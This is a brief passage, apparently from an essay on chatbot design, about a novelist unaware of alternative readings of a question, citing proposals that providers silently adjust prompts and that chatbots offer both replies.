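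Most novelists would ask once and have no reason to suspect that another reading was available. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider can change the prompt behind the scenes, so users don't have to. The chatbot could then offer the novelist both replies, as Conitzer and colleagues suggested.
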